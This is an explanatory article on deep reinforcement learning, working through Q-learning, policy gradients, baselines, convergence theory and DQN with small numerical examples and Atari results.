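# Deep reinforcement learning: how policy and value networks are trained, and the main ways training fails

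## Rewards, policies and values, and why tables stop working

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent takes an action, observes the result and receives a number called the reward. Training changes the agent's behaviour to maximise its total reward. Deep reinforcement learning stores what the agent has learned in neural networks. Engineers have used it to play Atari video games and Go, control robots and train the language models behind chatbots.

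In supervised learning, the more common way to train a neural network, every training input comes with the correct output. A reward gives much less information. It measures how well the agent did without showing what would have been better, and it may come late. In backgammon, the result arrives only after the last move. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, uses the term "temporal credit assignment" for the problem of dividing credit and blame among all the moves that led to the final result.

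### States, rewards and returns

The usual formal model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, and the standard textbook treatment is *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018). At each time step, the environment is in some state s, the agent picks an action a, and the environment produces a reward r and a new state s′. A function p(s′, r | s, a) gives the probability of each outcome. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that matters for the future. A single frame of a video game does not show which way a ball is moving, so DQN, an Atari-playing system from DeepMind, used the last four frames together as its state.

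Sutton and Barto treat the reward computation as part of the environment, outside the agent, even if the agent knows a lot about how it works. The reward defines the task, so in their model the agent cannot change it at will. Real systems do not always separate the agent from its reward this clearly.

A policy, π(a | s), is the agent's rule for acting: the probability of each action a in each state s. In deep reinforcement learning the rule is usually a neural network, and θ stands for its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. What the agent collects from some point onward is the return:

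G = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. No return can exceed the largest possible reward times 1/(1 − γ), so this bound is a useful check on estimates. The discount factor also affects which behaviour is best. If one action gives a reward of 1 now and another gives a reward of 2 one step later, the second is better only when γ is above 0.5.

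Because the policy and the environment can both be random, reinforcement learning uses expected returns, which are averages over that randomness. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows the policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in s and follows the policy after that. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. J(θ) is the expected return from the start of the task for the policy with parameters θ. Training aims to raise J. Policy gradient methods do this by adjusting θ directly, while other methods first learn Q and then derive a policy from it.

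### The Bellman equation

Everything the agent collects from now on equals the next reward plus γ times everything it collects from the following step on. In symbols, G at time t is r + γG at time t + 1. Averaging both sides over what the policy and the environment might do turns returns into values, and the result is the Bellman equation:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σ p(s′, r | s, a) (r + γ V(s′))

The second sum runs over all next states and rewards. A state's value is the expected sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state.

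Sutton and Barto work this through on a five-by-five grid where an agent moves north, south, east or west at random, with γ = 0.9. Leaving one special cell gives a reward of 10 and sends the agent to a cell near the bottom edge. Leaving another gives 5, bumping into the edge gives −1, and every other move gives 0. The centre cell has a value of 0.7, and its four neighbours have values of 2.3, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.7. The neighbours average 0.75, and 0.9 × 0.75 is 0.68, which rounds to the centre's 0.7 as the equation requires. Going north from the centre has a Q of 0.9 × 2.3, about 2.1, and so an advantage of about 1.4, while going south has an advantage of about −1.

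A state's value depends on the policy the agent follows. Under random wandering, the cell with a reward of 10 is worth only 8.8, because the agent then tends to run into the edge. Under the best policy, the same cell is worth 24.4, because the agent walks straight back and collects the 10 again every five steps.

For the best policy, the average over actions becomes a maximum:

Q\*(s, a) = Σ p(s′, r | s, a) (r + γ maxₐ′ Q\*(s′, a′))

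An agent that has Q\* can act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q\* value in each state, without a model of what the action will do.

### Q-learning by hand

Watkins (1989), in *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, introduced an algorithm called Q-learning, which estimates Q\* from experience without knowing p. The tabular version keeps one number for every pair of state and action. After each step it changes a single entry:

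Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

The quantity r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) is the target, and the step size α sets how far the entry moves towards it.

Suppose an environment has three states in a chain, A, B and C. The action "right" moves the agent from A to B and from B to C, and from C it ends the episode with a reward of 1. The action "left" moves the agent back one state, or leaves it in A. All other rewards are 0. In this example, γ = 0.9, α = 0.5, the table starts at zero, and the agent goes right all the way in every episode.

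| After episode | Q(A, right) | Q(B, right) | Q(C, right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| limit | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

In episode 1 only the last step has a nonzero target, and C moves halfway from 0 to 1. In episode 2 the target for B is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and B moves halfway to it. A gets its first positive value in episode 3. Value moves back only one state per episode, so on a chain of a hundred states the first state would stay at zero until the hundredth episode. If the agent instead stored the three steps of episode 1 and replayed them backwards, starting with C, A would have a positive value after one episode.

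The target for B contains the table's own estimate for C. Training an estimate towards a target that contains another estimate is called bootstrapping. The alternative, the Monte Carlo method, waits until the episode ends and uses the return the agent actually got, which in the chain would have raised A's value straight away. Bootstrapping can still give better forecasts, as Sutton and Barto show with an example of eight short episodes. In one, the agent starts in state X, moves to Y with no reward, and ends with no reward. In the other seven it starts in Y, and six of those end with a reward of 1. Monte Carlo estimates the value of X as 0, the only return observed from X. Bootstrapping estimates it as ¾, because X led to Y and six of the eight visits to Y ended with a reward of 1. If the process is Markov, ¾ is the better forecast. The disadvantage of bootstrapping is that any error in the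 estimate for Y becomes an error in the estimate for X.

The chain example so far assumed that the agent goes right. But all table entries start equal, so an agent that relied only on the table and broke ties in favour of "left" would stay in A forever. Agents therefore need to explore, which means taking actions that their current estimates do not favour in order to gather information. Under a common rule called ε-greedy, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate.

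Because the agent explores, the policy it follows differs from the greedy policy, and the table could hold the values of either. Suppose that after episode 3 the agent goes right from A to B and then explores by turning left. The Q-learning target for (A, right) is 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405, because Q-learning uses the highest action value in B, that of "right", whatever the agent does next. Q-learning thus estimates the value of the greedy policy from data that another policy produced, which makes it an off-policy method. An on-policy method learns about the policy that produces its data. Sarsa, the on-policy counterpart of Q-learning, uses the action the agent actually took, so its target is 0.9 × Q(B, left) = 0.

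Neither Q-learning nor Sarsa is always better. In another of Sutton and Barto's grids, the shortest route to the goal runs along a cliff, each step gives a reward of −1, and a fall gives −100. With ε fixed at 0.1, Q-learning learns the values of the shortest route, while Sarsa learns a longer, safer one. But the Q-learning agent collects less reward during training because its random moves sometimes take it over the edge.

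### What the table guarantees

Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the table converges to Q\* with probability 1. The proof needs bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1 (or a task that is certain to end). The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often. The step sizes for each entry must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, as with 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. The constant α = 0.5 in the chain breaks the step-size rule, but the table still converges because nothing in the chain is random.

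Their argument uses an imaginary deck of cards, stacked in order, with one past transition on each card. Drawing from this deck in a particular way defines an artificial decision process whose exact optimal values are the current entries of the Q-table. As the deck grows, the artificial process approaches the real one, so the table approaches Q\*. The cards need not come from one continuous run, so old data can serve as well as new.

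The theorem is strong, but it covers only what happens after infinitely many trials and sets no bound on how many are enough. It also applies only to look-up tables, and Watkins and Dayan warn that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly with other representations.

### Why a table fails

A table needs 6 entries for the three-state chain and 100 for the five-by-five grid. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, so storing one four-byte value for each would take 400 million terabytes. A Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, which gives at most 3³⁶¹ arrangements, or about 10¹⁷², some of which the rules forbid. The number of possible pictures on an Atari screen of 210 × 160 pixels in 128 colours has about 70,800 digits. Most of those pictures are noise that no game would display, but the ones that do occur are still far too many to list.

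Even with unlimited memory, a table would still fail, because each update changes only one entry. The entry for a state the agent has never visited keeps its initial value, whatever the agent has learned about nearly identical states, such as a backgammon position that differs by a single checker. Most states are never visited. In 200,000 games of 50 to 60 moves each, the typical length in human play, a program encounters roughly ten million positions, or one in ten trillion of those possible.

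A function approximator, such as a neural network, replaces the table with a formula that has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are states. Each update adjusts these parameters to move the estimate for the visited state towards its target, which also changes the estimates for other states, whereas a table update changes only one entry. This generalisation can improve estimates for states the agent has not visited, but it can also make other estimates worse.

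The chain shows both with a single parameter w. Suppose the estimates for going right are w in A, 2w in B and 3w in C, with w starting at 0. The standard gradient update changes w by the step size times the error times the state's multiplier. One visit to C with a target of 1 and a step size of 0.1 gives w = 0.1 × 1 × 3 = 0.3. The estimates are now 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, which is already the right order, whereas the table needed three episodes to change its estimate for A.

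The agent then visits B. The target is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the estimate is 0.6, so w rises to 0.342. This also raises the estimate for C to 1.03, above the largest return possible in the chain, although the agent has learned nothing new about C. B's target rises too, because it depends on C's estimate. No value of w fits all three states, whose true values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and correcting one state's estimate disturbs the others. A large network can fit far more than this formula can, but its states still share parameters.

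The convergence theorem no longer applies after this change. According to Sutton and Barto, almost all useful convergence results concern linear approximators like the one above or simpler ones. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), a textbook on the deep methods, lists assuming that tabular convergence carries over to neural networks as a practical pitfall. In bad cases the estimates diverge, growing without limit.

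It can still work very well. An early example was TD-Gammon, Tesauro's backgammon program, which used a neural network to estimate the outcome of a position. The network started from random weights and played both sides, and training moved each prediction towards the next one. After 200,000 games, with only the raw board as input, it matched Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and used hand-made features. Versions with those features added played much better, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point. Success in Go took another two decades. AlphaGo, a program that combined deep reinforcement learning with tree search, beat the top professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 (Plaat, 2026, *Learning to Play*).

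### High reward and the right reward

Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess program only for winning, because a program also rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. If such a program loses, training may have gone wrong and left it bad even at capturing, for example because its value estimates diverged or it never explored the moves that mattered. It may also lose after training went well, because it became very good at capturing pieces but neglected to protect its king.

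For any trained policy, we can therefore ask whether training found a policy with high reward and whether the reward was the right one. The remedies differ, because better optimisation helps the program that cannot capture but may make the other one lose more reliably. The training curve plots reward against experience, so it helps answer only the first question. Checking the reward itself requires a separate measure, such as the number of games the program wins.

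## Policy networks and the policy gradient

Q-learning picks actions by comparing estimated values, so a tiny change in one estimate can switch the agent from one action to another. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Sutton et al. (2000) identified these jumps as a key obstacle to proving that value-based methods with function approximation converge. They proposed giving the policy its own parameters θ and moving them in the direction that raises the expected return J. A small change in θ then makes only a small change in the policy. The method can also learn a policy that chooses actions at random, as the best policy in rock-paper-scissors does.

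### From network outputs to actions

A policy network takes the state as input. If the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions, such as the joystick positions of an Atari game, the network has one output per action. These outputs, the logits z, can be any numbers, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp(zₐ) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

A softmax policy gives two actions with equal logits a probability of 50% each, and raising one logit by 1 changes the probabilities to about 73% and 27%. Every action has a probability above zero. A language model picks its next word fragment in the same way, from many thousands of options.

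A robot's motor torque can take any value in a range, so the network cannot list a probability for every possible torque. Instead, it usually outputs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, from which the agent draws its action. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, noted that having two outputs lets the network learn how widely to explore separately from where to explore.

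### Deriving the gradient

The simplest example is a bandit, a task with one state and one step, whose actions are called arms. Suppose arm 1 gives a reward of 1 and arm 2 gives 0, and the policy has two logits, z₁ and z₂, that both start at 0. The agent then pulls each arm half the time, so the expected reward J is 0.5. The gradient ∇J gives the rate at which J changes with each parameter.

J is the average reward under the policy:

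J = Σₐ π(a) r(a)

The rewards do not depend on θ, so the derivative applies only to the probabilities:

∇J = Σₐ r(a) ∇π(a)

This sum runs over all actions, and an agent that has tried only one of them cannot compute it. But the derivative of log x is 1/x, so ∇log π(a) = ∇π(a) / π(a), and therefore ∇π(a) = π(a) ∇log π(a). Substituting this is the log-derivative trick:

∇J = Σₐ π(a) r(a) ∇log π(a)

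Each term now carries the probability π(a), which makes the sum an average over the actions that the policy itself takes:

∇J = E[ r(a) ∇log π(a) ]

The agent can estimate an average by sampling. It takes an action, observes a reward and multiplies the reward by ∇log π(a), the direction in parameter space that makes that action more likely.

For a softmax policy, the derivative of log π(a) is 1 − π(a) with respect to the chosen action's logit and −π(b) with respect to any other logit z_b. In the bandit, multiplying the derivative by the reward gives an estimate of the gradient on z₁. The estimate is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 after pulling arm 1 and −0.5 × 0 = 0 after pulling arm 2, and the average is the exact gradient, 0.25. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives the exact gradient for any softmax bandit as π(a) times the difference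 between the arm's reward and the policy's average reward, which here is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25.

Longer tasks need one more step. The probability of a whole episode is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's:

P(episode) = p(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × p(s₁, r₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × …

The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms do not contain θ, so their derivatives are zero, leaving only the sum of ∇log π(a | s) over the steps of the episode.

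So the method does not need a derivative of the environment or of the reward. The environment can be a game emulator, a physical robot or a person typing replies, and the reward can be a win or a loss, or whether a program passes its tests. The agent does not need to know the probabilities p either. Only the policy has to be differentiable, and its derivatives can be computed with backpropagation, the standard method for neural networks. For a Gaussian policy, the derivative of log π with respect to μ is (a − μ)/σ², so a positive reward moves the mean towards the action that earned it.

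### REINFORCE and the policy gradient theorem

Williams named the resulting family of algorithms REINFORCE. In its modern form, for tasks with many steps, it works as follows:

1. Run the current policy for one episode and record every state, action and reward.
2. For each step t, compute the return G_t from that step to the end.
3. For each step, compute ∇log π(a_t | s_t) by backpropagation.
4. Add α Σ γᵗ G_t ∇log π(a_t | s_t) to θ, where α is the step size.
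5. Discard the episode and start again with the new policy.

The last step makes REINFORCE an on-policy method, because the average in the derivation is over the current policy's actions and old episodes came from a different policy. Step 2 counts only later rewards because an action cannot affect earlier ones. Williams's own episodic version was especially slow because it credited or blamed every action in an episode equally for the final reward.

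Sutton and colleagues proved a more general result, the policy gradient theorem:

∇J = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s) Q(s, a)

Here d(s) is the sum of the probabilities of being in state s at each time t, weighted by γᵗ. REINFORCE follows from the policy gradient theorem by sampling states and actions and using the observed return in place of Q. Other estimates of Q can also be used, such as the output of a second network, the critic in actor-critic methods.

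The formula contains no derivative of d(s), which is surprising because changing the policy also changes which states the agent visits. The proof accounts for this by differentiating the Bellman equation. The gradient of V(s) is then the sum of a term for the changed action probabilities in s and γ times the expected gradient of V in the next state. Expanding the second term repeatedly leaves a sum over all later states, each contributing only its own change in action probabilities. The agent therefore doesn't have to estimate how its policy affects which states it visits.

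### Baselines

Adding 100 to both arms' rewards makes them 101 and 100. The difference between them is still 1, and the exact gradient on z₁ is still 0.5 × (101 − 100.5) = 0.25, but the single-sample estimates change a great deal.

| Rewards | Baseline | Estimate after pulling arm 1 | Estimate after pulling arm 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 101 and 100 | 0 | 50.5 | −50 | 0.25 |
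| 101 and 100 | 100.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the second row, both rewards are positive, so every pull raises the probability of whichever arm the agent chose. The gradient estimates have a standard deviation of about 50, and it takes about 40,000 samples to reduce the error of their average to the size of the gradient. The agent's first pull is arm 2 half the time. With a step size of 1, that pull moves z₁ to −50 and z₂ to 50, which leaves arm 1 with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

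In the third row, the remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward before the update. Both pulls then give a gradient estimate of exactly 0.25, and after a step of size 1 the agent picks the better arm 62% of the time, whichever arm it pulled first.

A baseline adds no bias, because its average contribution to the estimate is

E[ b ∇log π(a) ] = b Σₐ π(a) ∇log π(a) = b Σₐ ∇π(a) = b ∇ Σₐ π(a) = b ∇1 = 0

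The probabilities always add up to 1, so their derivatives add up to zero. In the bandit, the two values of the derivative on z₁ are 0.5 and −0.5, and they cancel. The proof requires that b not depend on the action, though it can depend on the state. b is usually an estimate of V(s), which makes Q − b an estimate of the advantage. GRPO, a method for training language models, instead compares each answer's reward with the average reward of several answers to the same prompt.

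As Williams also noted, the average reward is not always the baseline that gives the least noisy gradient estimates. Suppose the agent already pulls arm 1 with probability 0.9. The average reward is then 100.9, and subtracting it gives estimates of 0.01 from arm 1 and 0.81 from arm 2. A baseline of 100.1 gives 0.09 from both, which is the exact gradient. In practice the average is much easier to estimate, and Williams cites simulations in which the optimal baseline sped up learning only slightly.

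### What the method guarantees

Williams proved that the average REINFORCE update points along the gradient, but had no general theory of where the updates converge. Researchers later developed one for tabular softmax policies, which have a separate logit for every action in every state. Mei and colleagues showed that with exact gradients such a policy converges to the best one, and that the gap between their returns shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates. They assumed that episodes can start in any state, because otherwise the policy may never improve in states it does not reach.

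The constant in front of 1/t can be very large. For the bandit with rewards 1 and 0, the gradient on z₁ is π₁(1 − π₁), which is 0.25 when π₁ is 0.5 but only 0.0099 when π₁ is 0.99 or 0.01. So each update hardly changes a nearly deterministic policy, whether or not it favors the better arm. Mei and colleagues ran a bandit with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. Starting from 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, it took more than 7,000 updates to move away from the second-best arm. That arm started out more likely than the best one, so its logit rose faster. By the time it dominated, the best arm had little probability left and an advantage of only 0.1.

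Convergence can be much slower with many states. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed decision processes on which the method takes exponential time even with exact gradients. A common remedy is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the policy random. Mei and colleagues proved that the shortfall then shrinks exponentially fast, but this shortfall is measured against the best policy for the reward plus the bonus. In the two-armed bandit with a bonus of weight 0.5, that policy pulls the better arm only 88% of the time.

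Sampled gradients add the risk of settling on a bad action by chance. Williams described a learner that adjusts an action's probability directly rather than through a logit, and it always has some chance of choosing the worse action for good. Each time one action is rewarded, the other loses a fixed fraction of its probability, so the agent may never try it again. With a softmax, if the agent keeps choosing one action, the probability of the others falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, so the agent keeps returning to at least one other action. *Small steps no more* (2025) builds on this to prove that the sampled method finds the best action in a bandit with probability 1, for any constant step size, provided no two actions have the same average reward.

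The theorem applies even to the agent that pulled arm 2 first with rewards of 101 and 100, but that agent would need more than 10⁴³ pulls on average before it tried arm 1 again. Learning is also slow from less extreme starts. In simulations with ten arms and noisy rewards, *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) reports that when the best arm started with a low probability, there were long plateaus before it came to dominate.

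The natural policy gradient rescales the update so that it stays large when the policy is nearly deterministic. With exact gradients, it converges much faster than the plain policy gradient. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) shows that with sampled gradients it can get stuck on a bad arm in a bandit problem, while the plain method recovers.

Much less is known when actions or states share parameters. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) describes convergence of the standard method to the best policy as an open question, even for bandits whose logits are linear in features that can represent the rewards exactly. In *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs*, Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026) proved global convergence for linear features with an entropy bonus,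 if the features can represent the Q-function up to a term that depends only on the state. Their result is for gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps.

For neural networks, the general guarantee is only local. Sutton and colleagues proved that, with shrinking steps and a suitable estimate of Q, the gradient goes to zero. The policy then settles at a point where no small change helps, which may be far from the best policy. Even this guarantee may not apply to standard networks, because *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that existing convergence proofs rely on a property these networks rarely have.

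### The missing discount

Step 4 of REINFORCE multiplies each term by γᵗ, as the theorem requires. Most implementations omit this factor and discount only inside G_t. Nota and Thomas (2019) proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function.

Their example has two states. In the first, one action leads to the second state and the other ends the episode. In the second, one action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing. Each state has one parameter, and the probability of the good action is σ(θ₁) in the first state and σ(θ₂) in the second, where σ is now the logistic function, a softmax for two actions. The expected return is γσ(θ₁)σ(θ₂) with discounting and σ(θ₁)σ(θ₂) without. If γ is 0.9 and both parameters are 0, the discounted gradient is (0.1125, 0.1125) and the undiscounted one is (0.125, 0.125). The update without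 γᵗ is (0.1125, 0.125), so its first entry matches the discounted gradient and its second matches the undiscounted one.

No third objective fits either, because for any smooth function, the slope in θ₁ changes with θ₂ at the same rate as the slope in θ₂ changes with θ₁. Here the two rates are 0.056 and 0.0625, and they differ at every parameter setting.

A second example shows that this can matter. A single parameter sets the probability p of action 1 in every state, and γ is 0. In the first state, action 1 earns +1 and action 2 earns −1. In the second state, action 1 earns −2 but leads to a reward of 100, while action 2 earns +2 but leads to −100. Always choosing action 1 is best with or without discounting. The correct discounted gradient counts only the first state, so it raises p. The update without γᵗ also counts the second state, where the immediate reward is 4 higher for action 2,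 compared with 2 higher for action 1 in the first state. It therefore lowers p until the policy is the worst possible under both objectives.

Nota and Thomas checked eight popular deep algorithms and found that all eight leave the factor out, while only one of the original papers acknowledges the omission. In the October 2026 revision, they limit the theorem to the plain on-policy update with exact action values, so it does not cover updates that use replayed data or entropy bonuses. PPO optimises a substitute objective on a fixed batch of data, and the theorem does not rule out that it follows that objective's gradient within each batch.

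Leaving the factor out helps the agent learn from long episodes. With the factor included and γ = 0.99, the action at step 500 would get a weight of less than 0.007, and the agent would learn almost nothing from the later part of the episode. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* therefore treats the usual update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return, which is closer to what most users want. This explains why the factor is left out, but the counterexample still holds, and Nota and Thomas leave open why the update works so well in practice.

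### How far sampled gradients lie from the true one

The bandit's exact gradient takes one line of arithmetic, but for a neural network in a long task it can only be approximated with very many samples. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) did this for simulated walking robots trained with PPO and TRPO, two algorithms that limit how far each update can move the policy. At several points in training, they froze the policy, estimated its gradient from ten million state-action pairs, and treated the result as the true gradient. They then compared it with estimates from about 2,000 pairs, the number that standard implementations use per update. They measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

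The usual estimates matched the true gradient poorly, with a similarity that was sometimes zero or negative. The match was worst on the hardest task, a humanoid robot, and worsened as training went on. One likely reason is that steps from the same episode are not independent. If an agent stays upright for 1,000 steps, a batch of 2,000 steps contains only two episodes, so a better agent gets fewer independent samples per update.

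The agents still improved throughout. In a space with thousands of parameters, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so even a small positive similarity can be a real signal, and many small steps can add up. The baseline experiments support this. At 2,000 samples, using a learned value network as the baseline reduced the noise only slightly, but agents trained with it earned almost ten times as much reward as agents trained without a baseline.

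But more accurate gradients do not always mean better learning. *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2023) repeats the comparison with ten million samples while varying how the policy's outputs control a robot. On Reacher, where a simulated arm moves its tip to a target, the configurations that learned better had less accurate gradients. One possible reason is that noise in the gradient can move a policy out of a shallow local optimum where an exact gradient would leave it stuck.

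## Q networks: learning values with a neural network

REINFORCE discards each episode after a single update, but Q-learning can learn from old data that another policy produced. A Q network adds a neural network's ability to generalise. It takes a state and outputs a value estimate Q(s, a; θ) for every action, where θ again stands for the network's parameters.

Training a Q network is a regression problem, which means fitting a function to pairs of inputs and numbers. In ordinary regression the numbers come with the dataset. Here most of each number comes from the network itself, because Q-learning bootstraps. The gap between target and estimate is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

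δ = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ)

The loss is the average of δ² over a batch of transitions. θ⁻ stands for the parameters that compute the target, either the current θ or an older copy. The gradient step treats the target as a constant and changes only the estimate:

θ ← θ + α δ ∇Q(s, a; θ)

If every pair of state and action had its own parameter, this would be the tabular Q-learning rule.

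A low loss means that the estimates agree with one another and with the rewards in the data, but they can still be wrong. In the three-state chain, an agent that has never reached the end estimates 0 everywhere, and its loss is exactly 0.

### The DQN algorithm

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN, and trained it on seven Atari games. A 2015 version added a frozen copy of the network for computing targets. It repeats these steps:

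1. With probability ε take a random action, and otherwise take the action with the highest Q value.
2. Store the transition (s, a, r, s′) in a replay buffer, which holds the most recent million transitions.
3. Draw 32 transitions at random from the buffer.
4. For each one, compute the target r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) with the frozen copy, or just r if the episode ended.
5. Take a gradient step that moves Q(s, a; θ) towards the target.
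6. After several thousand updates, copy θ into θ⁻.

The input is the last four screens, converted to greyscale and shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels. The network has one output per joystick action (4 to 18, depending on the game), so a single pass gives all the values for the maximum in step 4. With 18 actions, the 2015 network has about 1.7 million parameters.

The replay buffer addresses three problems. First, consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a batch of them contains little information. Drawing transitions at random breaks up the correlation. Second, using each transition only once wastes data. The 2015 version draws 32 transitions for every four steps of play, so it uses each one about eight times. Third, the current policy affects which data the agent collects, which can create a feedback loop. Mnih and colleagues give the example of an agent whose best action is to move left. Its data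 then come mostly from the left of the screen, and if the best action switches to the right, the data switch too. The buffer mixes data from many past policies, so the training data change slowly.

The frozen copy, or target network, keeps the target from moving with every update. In the one-parameter version of the chain, the estimates for A, B and C were w, 2w and 3w, and w was 0.3 after one visit to C. If the agent then trains on B's transition ten times with a step size of 0.1, each update raises C's estimate, and therefore B's target, faster than B's own estimate, and w reaches 1.11. B's estimate is then 2.2, although no return in this task exceeds 1. With a frozen copy, B's target stays at 0.81 and the estimate settles there. The next copy raises the target to 1.09, so freezing slows the growth but doesn't stop it. Replay also helps here because it mixes in C's transition, whose target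 is always 1. With an equal mix of all three transitions, w settles at about 0.44.

The DQN team measured both parts by switching them on and off on five games, training for 10 million frames each time. Parr (2025), in *DQN and Atari Games*, a set of lecture slides, reproduces the scores:

| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
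| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

Replay made the larger difference on every game except Seaquest. These are the best scores over several learning rates and many evaluations during each run, so they show how well each variant can perform but not how often it fails.

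### The Atari result

The 2013 version beat all earlier methods on six of its seven games and a human expert on three. The 2015 study trained a separate network from scratch on each of 49 games, from pixels and the score, with the same architecture and settings throughout. The team had chosen those settings by informal search on five of the games. Each run lasted 50 million steps. CleanRL, a library of reinforcement learning code, counts this as 200 million frames because the agent acted only on every fourth frame. That is about 39 days of play at normal speed.

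*From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that DQN outperformed earlier machine learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. On more than half of the games, it scored above 75% of a professional games tester's level, on a scale where random play is 0%. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, so the ball bounced behind the bricks and cleared them.

DQN failed where rewards were rare. On Private Eye it reached less than 3% of the human level, and on Montezuma's Revenge it scored zero, the same as random play. In Montezuma's Revenge the player has to climb down ladders and get past a skull to reach a key before earning any points, and ε-greedy exploration almost never produces that sequence of moves. Without a reward, DQN has nothing to learn from, like the agent that never reaches the end of the chain.

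DQN also clipped its training rewards, counting every gain as +1 and every loss as −1, so that one learning rate could work for all games. Mnih and colleagues note that the agent then cannot distinguish large rewards from small ones. It learns to score often, even when fewer but larger rewards would earn more points.

### Multi-step returns and Rainbow

In the tabular chain, value moved back one state per episode because each target looked only one step ahead. A multi-step return adds up n rewards before it bootstraps:

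r₁ + γ r₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ rₙ + γⁿ maxₐ′ Q(sₙ, a′)

Here sₙ is the state n steps later. Setting n = 1 gives the ordinary target, and extending n to the end of the episode gives the Monte Carlo return. With n = 3, the first successful episode in the chain gives A a target of 0.81, its true value.

The disadvantage is that the n rewards depend on the actions the agent took at the time. Suppose the agent goes right from A to B, then explores by turning left, back to A. Even if all estimates are correct, the two-step target for going right from A is 0.81 × 0.81, about 0.66. This is too low because it includes a second move that the greedy policy would not make. A larger n also makes the target noisier, because it adds up more random rewards.

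*Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined multi-step returns with five other changes to DQN and trained the combined agent on 57 Atari games. Its scores are medians across the games, on a scale where a human expert scores 100%.

| Change to DQN | How it works | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 79% |
| Double Q-learning | One network picks the next action in the target and the other evaluates it | 117% |
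| Prioritised replay | Transitions with large TD errors come up more often | 140% (with double Q-learning) |
| Dueling network | Separate outputs for V and for the advantages, which the network adds together | 151% (with double Q-learning) |
| Noisy network | Learned noise in the weights replaces ε-greedy exploration | 118% |
| Distributional learning | The network predicts a distribution of returns | 164% |
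| All six changes, including three-step returns | | 223% |

Rainbow matched DQN's final performance after 7 million frames. Some of the single-change scores come from earlier publications with different tuning, so small gaps between rows mean little.

Hessel and colleagues also removed one component at a time from the full agent, which gave a different ranking. Prioritised replay and multi-step returns mattered most, and the full agent beat the versions without them on 53 of the 57 games. Distributional learning came next. Without it, the agent did as well for the first 40 million frames and then fell behind, mainly on games where it already played at about human level or better. Removing the dueling network or double Q-learning barely changed the median score, although each had helped when added to a plainer agent.

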